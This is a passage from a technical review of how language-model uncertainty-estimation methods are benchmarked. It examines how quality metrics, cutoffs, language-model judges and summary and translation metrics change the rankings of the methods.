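| TriviaQA | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| TriviaQA | Exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 |
| CoQA | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| CoQA | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 |
| CoQA | Exact match | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 |

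Semantic entropy leads in every row. A stricter criterion can only turn right labels into wrong ones, so the fall in the third column is the share of answers that change label. Moving from a cutoff of 0.3 to exact match relabels 11% of TriviaQA answers and 18% of CoQA answers. On CoQA, this shrinks semantic entropy's lead from 0.014 to 0.002.

The prompt for TriviaQA contained ten example questions with short answers, which kept the model's answers close to the references in format. Kuhn and colleagues also checked 200 answers per dataset by hand and found that the labels at the 0.3 cutoff were 96% accurate on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. This is good evidence that 0.3 suited their experiment, but little evidence that it would suit full-sentence answers. They also compared only two related methods, which can't show whether a ranking of more methods would have stayed the same.

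Aichberger and colleagues report that their method's advantage also holds across cutoffs. Their published scores use a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.5 and include a strong baseline that combines their improved entropy formula with ordinary sampling. On TruthfulQA, their method beats this baseline by 0.06 to 0.10. On CoQA, the two are within 0.005, and the baseline is ahead for one of the four models. The lead on TruthfulQA could plausibly survive a change of cutoff, but a CoQA lead as small as 0.002 could easily disappear.

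### Agreement with people

Santilli and colleagues tested cutoffs against their human labels for 150 answers from each of three datasets. For ROUGE-L F1 and the embedding metrics, agreement with the labels depended heavily on the cutoff, and the best cutoff differed between datasets. AlignScore agreed well with the labels at a wide range of cutoffs on all three datasets.

Some cutoffs gave nearly every answer the same label. This can happen because the prompt required the model to reply in a complete sentence. If the reference is one word, an answer can have at most three words to pass at a cutoff of 0.5, so almost any full sentence fails.

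Cohen's kappa exposes this problem, while plain accuracy can hide it. With p for the observed agreement and c for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers wrong and a metric marks every answer wrong. Its labels match human judgments 90% of the time, but chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

If the cutoff gives every answer the same label, AUROC is undefined because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. If only a few answers fall on one side, AUROC can be calculated but is very noisy. In a rough calculation for a method with an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.015 with 500 answers on each side of the cutoff. With 10 on one side and 990 on the other, it is about 0.08, which is larger than most gaps between methods in published comparisons.

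### Tuning the cutoff on human labels

One remedy is to label a sample of answers by hand and choose the cutoff that agrees best with those labels. Santilli and colleagues did this for BERTScore and chose 0.8. They then measured agreement on the same labels, which makes BERTScore look slightly better than it would on new answers. Even with this advantage, it agreed with the human labels less than the judges did.

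A tuned cutoff may not work well in another study. Santilli and colleagues found that the best value depends on the task and on how wordy the answers are, so a new model or prompt may require tuning on a new sample. Tuning also can't separate answers with the same score, such as the two sentences in the example above. The cutoff with the fewest labelling errors may not give the fairest ranking of the methods, because the ranking depends on which answers are mislabelled.

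### Measures that take continuous quality

The other remedy is to drop the cutoff and use the quality scores directly, as *LM-Polygraph* (2023) and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) do with PRR. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve also works if researchers keep the scores continuous. Huang and colleagues calculated this area from binary labels, and the results again changed with the cutoff.

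These measures still contain cutoffs, but they average over all of them. A quality score of 0.4 passes 40% of the possible cutoffs between 0 and 1. The average quality of a set of answers therefore equals its accuracy averaged over every cutoff, and the same is true of the area under the rejection curve:

area with continuous scores = average of area(t) over all t from 0 to 1

A cutoff of 0.9 gets as much weight as one of 0.3, whether or not either is a defensible definition of a right answer. PRR is also an average over cutoffs, but it gives more weight to those where a perfect ordering would help most. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend a similar average over settings such as the sampling temperature, so that researchers can't report only the value that makes their method look best. Continuous scores likewise prevent researchers from reporting only a favorable cutoff.

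Averaging over cutoffs or using raw scores does not correct for a biased metric. If ROUGE-L gives long correct answers low scores at every cutoff, the average is low too. In the six-answer example at the start, PRR with raw ROUGE-L scores was still higher for the method that humans ranked second.

Huang and colleagues proposed a third measure, the *rank-calibration error*. It sorts the answers by uncertainty into bins of equal size and calculates the average quality in each bin. For each bin, it then compares the share of other bins with lower or equal uncertainty to the share with higher or equal quality. The error is the average difference between these two shares. It is 0 if quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises, about 0.33 if the bins are in random order, and 0.5 if quality rises steadily with uncertainty.

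The measure needs no cutoff, yet its ranking changes with the metric. These are the errors for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where lower is better:

| Method | ROUGE-L | Rank | METEOR | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.038 | 1 | 0.146 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.059 | 2 | 0.209 | 6 |
| Degree matrix | 0.126 | 3 | 0.131 | 1 (tied) |
| Graph eigenvalues | 0.129 | 4 | 0.131 | 1 (tied) |
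| Eccentricity | 0.151 | 5 | 0.156 | 4 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.181 | 6 | 0.194 | 5 |

METEOR, another overlap metric from machine translation, gives more weight to recall than to precision. Replacing ROUGE-L with METEOR moves semantic entropy from second place to last, although its gap to verbalised confidence is too small to be reliable. Semantic entropy's error rises by 0.15, far more than the variation of about 0.01 between resampled datasets. The difference between metrics is even larger for sequence probability on Llama-2's answers to SQuAD, where the error is 0.072 with embedding similarity and 0.419 with METEOR, which is worse than a random order.

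Rank-calibration error also does not measure how much quality differs between the bins. Suppose two methods sort the same answers into four bins. From most to least certain, the average quality is 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for method 1, and 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 for method 2. Method 1 has two bins in the wrong order, so its error is 0.17, while method 2 has an error of 0. But a system that answers only the most certain half of the questions would have an average quality of 0.75 with method 1 and 0.62 with method 2. Method 2 therefore has the better rank-calibration error, although it is less useful for selective prediction.

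### Partly matching and partly right

Continuous measures also change what a study tests. In the example with Canberra and John Locke, a method gets a perfect PRR if it ranks answers by their ROUGE-L scores, which means withholding the right sentence about Canberra before the wrong answer "John Locke". A method that ranks all three right answers above both wrong ones gets a PRR of 0.96.

An overlap of 0.4 doesn't mean an answer is 40% right. Graded scores suit a task like writing titles, where one title can be better than another without either being wrong. Chen, Da and colleagues point out that AUROC has no clear meaning in such tasks, because it needs a binary definition of failure. Most factual questions do have such a definition. A developer who has to limit the number of wrong answers that reach users needs to know the selective risk, which the average overlap of the released answers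 doesn't measure.

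## Do language-model judges settle the ranking?

Language-model judges usually label answers more accurately than overlap metrics do, but they don't settle which uncertainty method is best. A judge can agree with people on more than nine answers in ten and still lead to the wrong method being ranked first, because the ranking depends on which answers the judge mislabels. Ilia and Aziz tested this with human labels for about 1,200 answers. In 11 of their 12 model-dataset combinations, the method that ranked first under at least one metric that agreed well with people ranked lower under the human labels.

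### Agreement with people

The best-known evidence for language-model judges comes from Santilli and colleagues, who collected four human judgments on each of 450 model answers to questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The raters saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing. They had to ignore their own knowledge and could accept extra detail if it didn't contradict the reference.

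The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed most closely with these raters and ranked the uncertainty methods similarly. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend judges, because a metric that makes fewer errors has fewer that could correlate with the uncertainty scores.

All 450 answers in the human check came from Qwen2.5-7B, and the prompted judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family. Three of the four models in the main comparison belong to other families, and the check includes none of their answers. AlignScore, which is unrelated to Qwen, also agreed well with humans, so the shared family can't be the whole reason for the judge's good agreement.

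The check also can't detect faulty references. If a reference is out of date, the raters and the judge will both reject an answer that is now correct, and the check will count this as agreement.

### Small audits

Some papers from 2026 use a language-model judge and defend it with a small audit. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* uses Llama-3-70B to rate each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An answer counts as right if it scores above 0.5, or above 0.9 for translations and summaries. The researchers compared these ratings with GPT-4o's on 100 answers. The two judges gave the same rating to 93 answers and different ratings to seven. They disagreed about whether the answer was right in only two of those seven cases, and the researchers sided with GPT-4o both times.

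The researchers also read 100 of Mistral's answers to TriviaQA and TruthfulQA questions and disagreed with the judge on fewer than 6%. This rules out a gross fault, such as rejecting most long answers. But with five disagreements in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

Such an audit also doesn't show where the errors fall. The paper's new method adds disagreement between models to disagreement among one model's samples. On TruthfulQA, this raises the average AUROC only from 0.533 to 0.557. In the worst case, errors on 5% of the answers can shift an AUROC by about 0.10, so the audit can't show that a lead of 0.024 is real. The lead is 0.15 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Labelling errors are much less able to explain a lead of that size, but the human check didn't include HotpotQA.

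A higher AUROC after a switch to a language-model judge is not evidence that the judge labels answers more accurately. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) used a small Llama judge instead of word overlap to relabel 790 TruthfulQA answers. The share of answers labelled right rose from 25.9% to 54.6%, partly because word overlap had left 36.5% undecided. The AUROC of mean token entropy rose from 0.571 to 0.599, and Liu concludes that label quality matters. More accurate labels could raise AUROC, but so could judge errors that happen to correlate with the entropy scores.

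The judge's labels agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's own answer templates (kappa = 0.487). Under the judge's labels, token entropy is only 0.011 ahead of the next method, which compares sampled answers by embedding similarity. Liu tested this difference and found that it was not significant.

Even small audits of automatic labels are uncommon. In Ilia and Aziz's survey, only 23% of the papers with automatic labels compared them with human ones. The share was slightly higher among papers with a language-model judge, at eight out of 26. Another seven papers didn't make clear how they had labelled the answers.

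Ilia and Aziz found no standard judge in their survey. Researchers used models from Llama-3-8B to GPT-4.1 with different prompts, so two papers that both report "LLM-as-a-judge" labels may have used very different metrics. Ilia and Aziz also note that researchers check the ranking against human labels even less often than they check the judge's labels. The survey selected papers by searching titles for words such as "uncertainty" and "calibration" and then reading the candidates, so it will have missed studies with other titles.

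### How the best method loses its place

Ilia and Aziz made that second check themselves. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous, with more than one acceptable answer. They gave every question to Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 0.5 billion. One of the researchers labelled the answers, about 100 for each combination of model and question set. An answer had to contain at least one of the reference answers to count as right, and refusals counted as wrong.

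The seven uncertainty methods included sequence probability, P(True), verbalised confidence and semantic entropy. A fifth, length-normalised sequence probability, ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. Predictive entropy measured how often each exact wording occurred among ten sampled answers, and *semantic confidence* was the share of those samples that an inference model classified as not contradicting the answer.

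The automatic metrics were exact match, token F1, BLEU, ROUGE-L, embedding similarity and BERTScore, with various cutoffs, and two judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. To compare the metrics with the human labels, Ilia and Aziz calculated another F1 score, which counts answers instead of words:

F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails)

A false pass is a wrong answer that the metric accepts, and a false fail is a right answer that it rejects. Ilia and Aziz call a metric good if its F1 is above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad below 0.3. The good group also includes metrics other than language-model judges. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the three best metrics were the two judges and ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.1.

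On the ambiguous questions, P(True) was the best method for Llama 8B and predictive entropy was the worst. The table shows their average results under each group of metrics.

| Method and measure | Human labels | Good metrics | Medium metrics | Bad metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), rank | 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| P(True), AUROC | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Predictive entropy, rank | 7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
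| Predictive entropy, AUROC | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Under bad metrics, the best method, P(True), drops almost to last place and does worse than chance, while the worst method moves up to the middle. A researcher who relied on these metrics would reject P(True) and might keep a method that barely works. Good metrics give a much more accurate ranking, but P(True)'s average rank of 1.4 means that it didn't come first under at least one of them.

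Other methods rank about the same whichever metric is used. Sequence probability was the best method for Llama 3B on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.88, and its average rank was 2.2 under good metrics, 1.4 under medium ones and 2.1 under bad ones. In this case, the best method ranked slightly lower under good metrics than under bad ones.

### Similar F1, different rankings

To see how well F1 predicts a metric's ranking, Ilia and Aziz compared each automatic ranking with the human one. They used *rank-biased overlap*, which measures how many methods two rankings share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the top places. Metrics with a higher F1 generally matched the human ranking better, but metrics with nearly the same F1 could differ considerably in how well they matched it, even when their F1 was between 0.8 and 0.9. Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how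 many pairs two rankings put in the same order, gave similar results.

F1 counts the errors but ignores the confidence that each uncertainty method gave to the mislabelled answers. Depending on that confidence, the same error can help or hurt a method:

| Error by the metric | Method was unsure of the answer | Method was sure of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| False fail | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
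| False pass | AUROC falls | AUROC rises |

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, and two uncertainty methods both have a true AUROC of 0.80. A judge makes one mistake and marks a correct answer as wrong. Method 1 ranked this answer as the least certain of the 100, and method 2 ranked it as the most certain.

With human labels, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and each method orders 2,000 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.80. After the judge mistakenly marks one right answer as wrong, there are 49 × 51 = 2,499 pairs. Method 1 ranked that answer below all the others, so it loses no correct pairs and gains 49, one for each remaining right answer. Its AUROC rises to 2,049 / 2,499, or 0.82. Method 2 ranked the answer above all the others, so it loses 50 correct pairs and gains none. Its AUROC falls to 1,950 / 2,499, or 0.78. Although the judge's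 F1 is 0.99, two methods that tie under human labels now differ by 0.04 in AUROC.

False passes and false fails can also cancel out for one method but not for another. Ilia and Aziz plotted the confidence scores of mislabelled answers for the three best metrics on Llama 8B's TriviaQA answers. With ROUGE-L at a cutoff of 0.1, the effects of the errors nearly cancelled out for semantic entropy but made verbalised confidence look worse. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the errors made verbalised confidence look less bad than with ROUGE-L, but seemed to hurt sequence probability's results more. Switching between these two metrics could therefore change which method looks better, although both agree well with people.

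Each of these plots shows only a few errors. If a metric correctly accepts 55 right answers, an F1 of 0.9 means it made about 12 mistakes. The plots illustrate well how the distortion arises, but the same two metrics could show a different pattern on another 100 questions.

Another weakness of F1 is that it ignores the wrong answers that a metric correctly rejects. As a result, a metric that accepts everything counts as good, with an F1 above 0.7, whenever the model gets more than 54% of the questions right, even though the metric's labels would be useless for ranking.

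F1 also depends on how accurate the answering model is. If a metric correctly labels 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, its F1 on 100 answers is 0.90 when 50 are right. When only ten are right, it accepts nine of them along with nine wrong ones, and its F1 falls to 0.64, which would move it from the good group to the medium one.

### Do the most informative methods suffer most?

Ilia and Aziz conclude that labelling errors tend to misrepresent the most informative methods most. Part of this pattern would appear even if the errors were unrelated to the uncertainty scores. Such errors shrink every method's margin over chance by the same proportion, so the best methods lose the most.

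The results for good metrics fit this explanation. Over the 12 combinations, the best method's AUROC averages 0.78 with human labels and falls by about 0.04 under good metrics, so its lead over chance (0.5) shrinks by about 14%. The worst method averages 0.58, so the same percentage shrinkage would lower its average by only about 0.01, and its average in fact hardly changes.

The bad metrics' errors must be correlated with the uncertainty scores, favouring some methods and penalising others, because shrinkage can't explain the results. Shrinkage would keep each method's AUROC on the same side of 0.5, but under bad metrics the best method falls below 0.5 in four of the 12 combinations. On average, the best method also loses about 0.12 AUROC, while the worst gains about 0.12.

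Shrinkage also leaves the order unchanged, apart from chance variation, so it can't explain the lost ranks. For each group of metrics, the table averages the published ranks over all combinations that use a metric in that group (12 for good and bad metrics, 11 for medium ones).

| Rank with human labels | Good metrics | Medium metrics | Bad metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
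| 7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

If a metric ranked seven methods at random, each would have an average rank of 4. Under bad metrics, the truly best, middle and worst methods all average close to 4, so we can learn almost nothing about the true order from these averages. We would expect any metric that scrambles the order to move the best method down and the worst up, because they start at the ends of the ranking. The best method's loss of rank therefore doesn't show that good methods are especially vulnerable to bad metrics.

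A method's rank under bad metrics seems to depend more on the kind of method than on its quality. In three of the 12 combinations, the best method was sequence probability or its length-normalised version. These three winners had an average rank of 1.6 under bad metrics, and their AUROC rose. In the other nine combinations, the winner was P(True), verbalised confidence or semantic confidence, and its average rank under bad metrics was 5.3.

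One likely reason is that bad metrics such as exact match accept only certain wordings, usually short and common ones that a model also gives a high probability. P(True), verbalised confidence and semantic confidence are meant to assess the content of an answer, so they gain less from a metric that depends on its wording.

Predictive entropy fits this explanation too. It was the worst method in nine of the combinations. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, however, bad metrics raised it from last place to an average rank of 1.3 and increased its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.96. A model that answers in full sentences rarely repeats a sentence word for word, so its entropy is high even when the samples agree. Exact match also marks most of these sentences wrong. The probability scores won only three times, so this explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

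### What 100 answers can show

An AUROC of 0.79 has a standard error of roughly 0.045 when it is calculated from 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The best method is therefore not always clear, since the top method leads the fourth by 0.05 or less in three of the 12 combinations. The evidence is stronger in the main example, where P(True) leads by 0.11.

Small samples also exaggerate how far the best method falls when the metric changes. A method that ranks first on 100 answers has probably benefited from chance in the labels, and it tends to lose part of that advantage when another metric changes some of them. Chance has probably lowered the score of the last-place method, so that method tends to rise.

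Ilia and Aziz tested the stability of their results by drawing ten samples of 20 questions and averaging the scores, and they found a similar pattern. But all the samples came from the same 100 questions, so their averages should be close to the original results. The test can't show what would happen with new questions.

The other researcher also labelled Llama 8B's answers to TriviaQA and to the ambiguous questions used in the main example. The two researchers agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on the ambiguous questions. If about half the answers were right, a kappa of 0.75 means they disagreed on about 12 of the 100. The automatic metrics distorted the results in a similar way under both sets of labels, so the main finding doesn't depend on one person's judgement.

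On TriviaQA, Ilia and Aziz also measured selective risk at 80% coverage and coverage at a risk of 20%. The better methods again lost more, so the pattern isn't specific to AUROC.

The researchers are more confident about telling metrics apart than about ranking uncertainty methods. They estimated each metric's F1 with a statistical model that allows for annotator mistakes. For example, after one person marks an answer correct, the model starts with a 75% chance that the answer is correct. Even so, about 100 labels were enough to separate good metrics from bad ones. Choosing between two good metrics is harder because their F1 ranges overlap, and metrics with similar F1 scores can rank the uncertainty methods differently.

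The experiment covers short answers from four small models, and the two judges were a small commercial model and an open model with 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is unclear how much this would improve the ranking, since the remaining mistakes could still be on answers that one method is unsure of.

### Changed verdicts

A judge that samples at random may accept an answer on one call and reject it on the next. To avoid this, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) set their judge's temperature to 0 in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* and used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o-mini. The Llama-3-70B judge in the audit described above also ran without random sampling. These settings make the labels easier to reproduce, although the output of a model behind an online service can still vary slightly between calls.

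Changed verdicts matter most when a study has few answers. In the example with 100 answers, one changed verdict moved an AUROC by 0.02. Three could move it by up to about 0.06, more than many published gaps between methods. If researchers rerun the judge when they add a new method, part of the measured gap may come from differences between the old and new labels.

Neither Santilli and colleagues nor Ilia and Aziz report how often their judges changed a verdict on a second call, so we don't know how much this affected their rankings. A judge that always repeats its verdict can still be wrong, and repeated calls will then neither reveal the mistake nor average it out.

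### Judges related to the model or the method

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of closely related models, too favourably. Including a reference answer in the prompt limits this bias, because the judge only has to compare two texts. Self-preference can still affect borderline cases, or questions where the judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference.

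Self-preference distorts the ranking if the judge accepts wrong answers that the model was confident in. This is plausible when the judge and the model are related, because they learn from similar data and may both assign high probability to the same false answer. A probability score would then look better than it is, because many confident mistakes would count as correct.

Ilia and Aziz's results hint at self-preference, but the evidence rests on few answers. Llama-3.1-8B was both an answering model and a judge. When it judged its own TriviaQA answers, the wrong ones it accepted tended to have a high length-normalised sequence probability, which favoured that confidence method. A fair test would compare these errors with the same judge's errors on answers from unrelated models.

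The overlap is even closer with P(True), because Llama 8B assesses its own answer twice, once without the references and once with them. If it ignores the references, the uncertainty score and the label are almost the same measurement, and P(True) will look excellent whether or not the answers are right. Santilli and colleagues warn against such overlaps but expect judges' low error rate to limit the effect.

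Other studies have similar overlaps. The Llama-3-70B judge also labels answers from Llama-3.1-8B, while the human audit covered only Mistral's answers. In Ren and colleagues' study, which tests whether models can explain why they can't answer, GPT-4o-mini is both the judge and one of the 18 models tested. On questions that require specialised knowledge, it marks 15.6% of its own answers as correct, compared with 10.4% for the larger GPT-4o. Self-preference could contribute to this gap, but GPT-4o-mini was also much worse at recognising the limits of its knowledge, so it may have attempted more questions.

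Researchers can avoid these overlaps by choosing a judge from another family. Liu, for example, used a Llama model to label a Qwen model's answers. That judge had only 3 billion parameters, and its labels matched the answer templates moderately well. A larger Qwen judge might have made fewer mistakes, but if those mistakes correlated more strongly with the answering model's confidence, the resulting ranking could still have been less fair.

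## What happens in translation, summaries and long answers?

In translation and summarisation, changing the quality metric also changes which uncertainty method ranks first. The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues scores the same outputs with two metrics in six combinations of model and dataset, and the best method differs between the metrics in all six. Metric errors may explain some of these differences, as they do in question answering. But rankings can also differ because the metrics measure different qualities, in which case both rankings can be right.

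### Good in one respect, bad in another

A translation or summary can be good in one respect and poor in another. *Adequacy* means that a translation keeps the meaning of the source, and *fluency* means that it reads naturally. A summary has *faithfulness* if the source supports everything in it, and *coverage* if it includes the important points.

Suppose a news article reports that a council will close three libraries and also mentions a protest. The reference summary is "The council will close three libraries to save £2 million". One model outputs "Residents protested outside town hall on Tuesday", which is true but misses the main point. Another outputs "The council will close five libraries to save £2 million", which has the main point but the wrong number.

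The first summary shares no words with the reference, so its ROUGE-L F1 is 0. The second matches nine of the ten words and scores 0.90. A metric that measures faithfulness by checking the summaries against the article would score the first higher, whereas ROUGE-L is a rough measure of coverage here. An uncertainty method that is good at spotting wrong numbers would do well under the faithfulness metric and gain nothing under ROUGE-L.

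### What AlignScore, SummaC and COMET reward

AlignScore splits the text it checks into sentences and the source into longer chunks. For each sentence, it finds the chunk that supports it best, and then it averages over the sentences:

AlignScore = average over sentences s of [ highest p(chunk c supports s) over all chunks c ]

A summary with one well-supported sentence (0.9) and one poorly supported sentence (0.3) scores 0.6. A summary that copies a single minor sentence from the article scores close to 1, because the formula doesn't penalize omissions. Agnimo and colleagues explain that checking the response against a reference gives a kind of precision, while checking the reference against the response gives a kind of recall.

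SummaC, an older metric for summaries, applies an ordinary natural language inference model to every pairing of an article sentence with a summary sentence. Its simplest version takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. Another version learns to combine all the scores. Both versions measure faithfulness but not coverage. Because SummaC compares single sentences, it can miss support that is spread over several sentences of the article.

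COMET uses a multilingual network to turn the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, then predicts from them the rating a person would give the translation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* notes that COMET captures both adequacy and fluency. It combines them in one number, so readers can't tell from a low score whether the translation is wrong or just clumsy.

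*Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (2025) uses XCOMET, a later version of COMET, as its standard of translation quality. The paper relies on a 2024 finding by Dinh and colleagues that such metrics are good enough to rank methods that estimate translation quality without a reference. This evidence is more relevant than agreement on individual translations because it concerns how methods are ranked.

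### The same outputs under two metrics

Vashurin and colleagues tested 28 uncertainty methods on one-sentence news summaries (XSum) and on translations into English from French (WMT14) and German (WMT19). They generated the outputs with Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B, both without instruction tuning. They scored each method by PRR, the share of a perfect ordering's gain that the method achieves, and only counted rejection rates up to 50% so that extreme rejection couldn't inflate the scores.

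| Model and dataset | Best under ROUGE-L or COMET | Best under AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Stable LM, XSum | Conditional PMI (0.61) | Semantic entropy and degree matrix, entailment (0.30) |
| Mistral, XSum | Conditional PMI (0.32) | Number of semantic sets (0.31) |
| Stable LM, French | SAR (0.44) | Degree matrix, entailment (0.21) |
| Stable LM, German | Sequence probability and SAR (0.50) | Degree matrix, entailment (0.31) |
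| Mistral, French | Mean token entropy (0.42) | Eccentricity, entailment (0.24) |
| Mistral, German | Mean token entropy (0.51) | Eccentricity, entailment (0.30) |

The middle column shows results under ROUGE-L for summaries and under COMET for translations. The number of semantic sets is the number of groups left after an inference model combines samples with the same meaning.

Conditional pointwise mutual information, or conditional PMI, compares how likely the model finds its words with and without the article x:

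U = −(1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) + (λ/L) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The second sum, weighted by λ, includes only tokens where the model's entropy is above a set level. Words that would be likely even without the article raise the uncertainty score, so a summary full of stock phrases looks uncertain.

| Method on XSum | Stable LM, ROUGE-L | Stable LM, AlignScore | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, AlignScore |
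|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional PMI | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Degree matrix, entailment | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Perplexity | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −0.15 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| TokenSAR | −0.01 | −0.45 | 0.06 | −0.36 |

For Stable LM, conditional PMI drops from first place under ROUGE-L to fifteenth under AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that weaknesses in ROUGE-L explain conditional PMI's high score. But for Mistral, conditional PMI scores similarly under the two metrics (0.32 and 0.28), so something about Stable LM's summaries must also contribute.

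For both models, mean token entropy performs worse under AlignScore than under ROUGE-L. Withholding the summaries with the highest entropy is about as good as withholding summaries at random under ROUGE-L, but much worse than random under AlignScore, because it removes the better summaries.

The AlignScore results for summaries are doubtful. The average score is only 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, so at most 6% and 14% of their summaries can score above 0.5, and PRR depends heavily on where a few summaries fall in the ranking. Vashurin and colleagues also describe AlignScore as comparing the output with the reference. A low score against a one-sentence reference doesn't show that a summary is unfaithful to the article. In their later study of length effects, they compare summaries with the article instead.

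The translations don't have this problem, since their average AlignScore is between 0.81 and 0.85. These are the results for German:

| Method | Stable LM, COMET | Stable LM, AlignScore | Mistral, COMET | Mistral, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| SAR | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Degree matrix, word overlap | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
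| Degree matrix, entailment | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Conditional PMI | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

Most methods score far lower under AlignScore, but the entailment version of the degree matrix drops much less and overtakes them. SAR is a reasonable compromise because it has the best average rank for both models across all six columns of the benchmark's results, although it never ranks first under AlignScore. Conditional PMI is the best method for summaries under ROUGE-L but is worse than chance for translation under both metrics.

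### Entailment in both the method and the metric

Every method that wins under AlignScore uses a natural language inference model to compare the sampled outputs, and no method that wins under ROUGE-L or COMET does. AlignScore was also trained partly on inference data, so it may make the same mistakes as the methods that win under it.

The benchmark includes three graph scores (the degree matrix, eccentricity and a sum of eigenvalues), each in a word-overlap version and an entailment version. Both versions use the same samples and formula, which makes the comparison fairly close. Two models and two language pairs give twelve such comparisons for translation. The word-overlap version does better in all twelve with COMET as the quality metric, by 0.03 to 0.09, and the entailment version does better in all twelve with AlignScore, by 0.14 to 0.21.

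This pattern could arise because the uncertainty method and the quality metric make the same mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* found that inference models often fail to recognise the same fact in different forms. Pairs of correct answers with very different lengths had an average similarity of only 0.29. Pairs of a correct sentence and a bare reference answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris", averaged 0.27. The first kind of comparison is used in uncertainty methods and the second in quality metrics. When an output can be phrased in many ways, an inference model could therefore give it a high uncertainty score and a low quality score even if it contains no errors.

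The two metrics may also rank methods differently because the methods are good at predicting different kinds of error. AlignScore measures meaning, so a method that checks whether samples agree in meaning should predict errors of meaning well. COMET also reflects fluency, which may favour methods based on wording and token probabilities.

Vashurin and colleagues didn't design the benchmark to separate these explanations. Human ratings of the same translations would help to do so, because people don't share the inference model's mistakes. The closest available evidence comes from Agnimo and colleagues, who tested the same graph scores against RAGTruth's human labels of unsupported passages. Averaged over three models, entailment gave an AUROC about 0.05 higher than word overlap for two of the graph scores and 0.10 lower for the third. Entailment therefore didn't have the consistent advantage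 it had under AlignScore. But the task and the models were different, so this doesn't prove that the advantage in translation was an artefact.

The question affects the benchmark's practical advice. Vashurin and colleagues recommend sampling-based methods for longer outputs, partly because of results grouped by output length. For outputs over 210 characters, the entailment version of the degree matrix has a PRR of 0.63, compared with 0.26 for sequence probability, both calculated with AlignScore.

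This kind of overlap also occurs outside entailment. For summaries, *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* measures quality with BARTScore, the average log-probability that another language model assigns to the summary's tokens given the article. Log-perplexity is the same calculation with a different model. A summary made of common phrases could score well on both, even if it is inaccurate.

### One label for each claim

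A single label works poorly for a long answer. If one of the twenty statements in a biography is false, marking the whole text wrong ignores the nineteen true ones, and an average score of 0.95 doesn't show where the error is. Labelling each claim separately avoids both problems and lets a system withhold or flag one statement instead of the whole text.

Vashurin and colleagues built such a test from biographies of 100 people. GPT-4 labelled each claim in the biographies as supported, unsupported or unknown, and the researchers discarded the unknown ones. Each uncertainty method scored a claim using only the claim's own tokens. Sequence probability, for example, multiplies those tokens' probabilities. AUROC measures how well the scores separate supported claims from unsupported ones.

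This change rules out methods that compare sampled texts, because another sample may not contain the claim at all. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), a method designed for claims, did best in four of the five combinations of model and language, and tied with P(True) on Chinese. On Mistral's English biographies it reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for sequence probability. For whole XSum summaries, CCP's PRR was between −0.09 and 0.06, so a developer relying on a study of complete texts could have rejected it.

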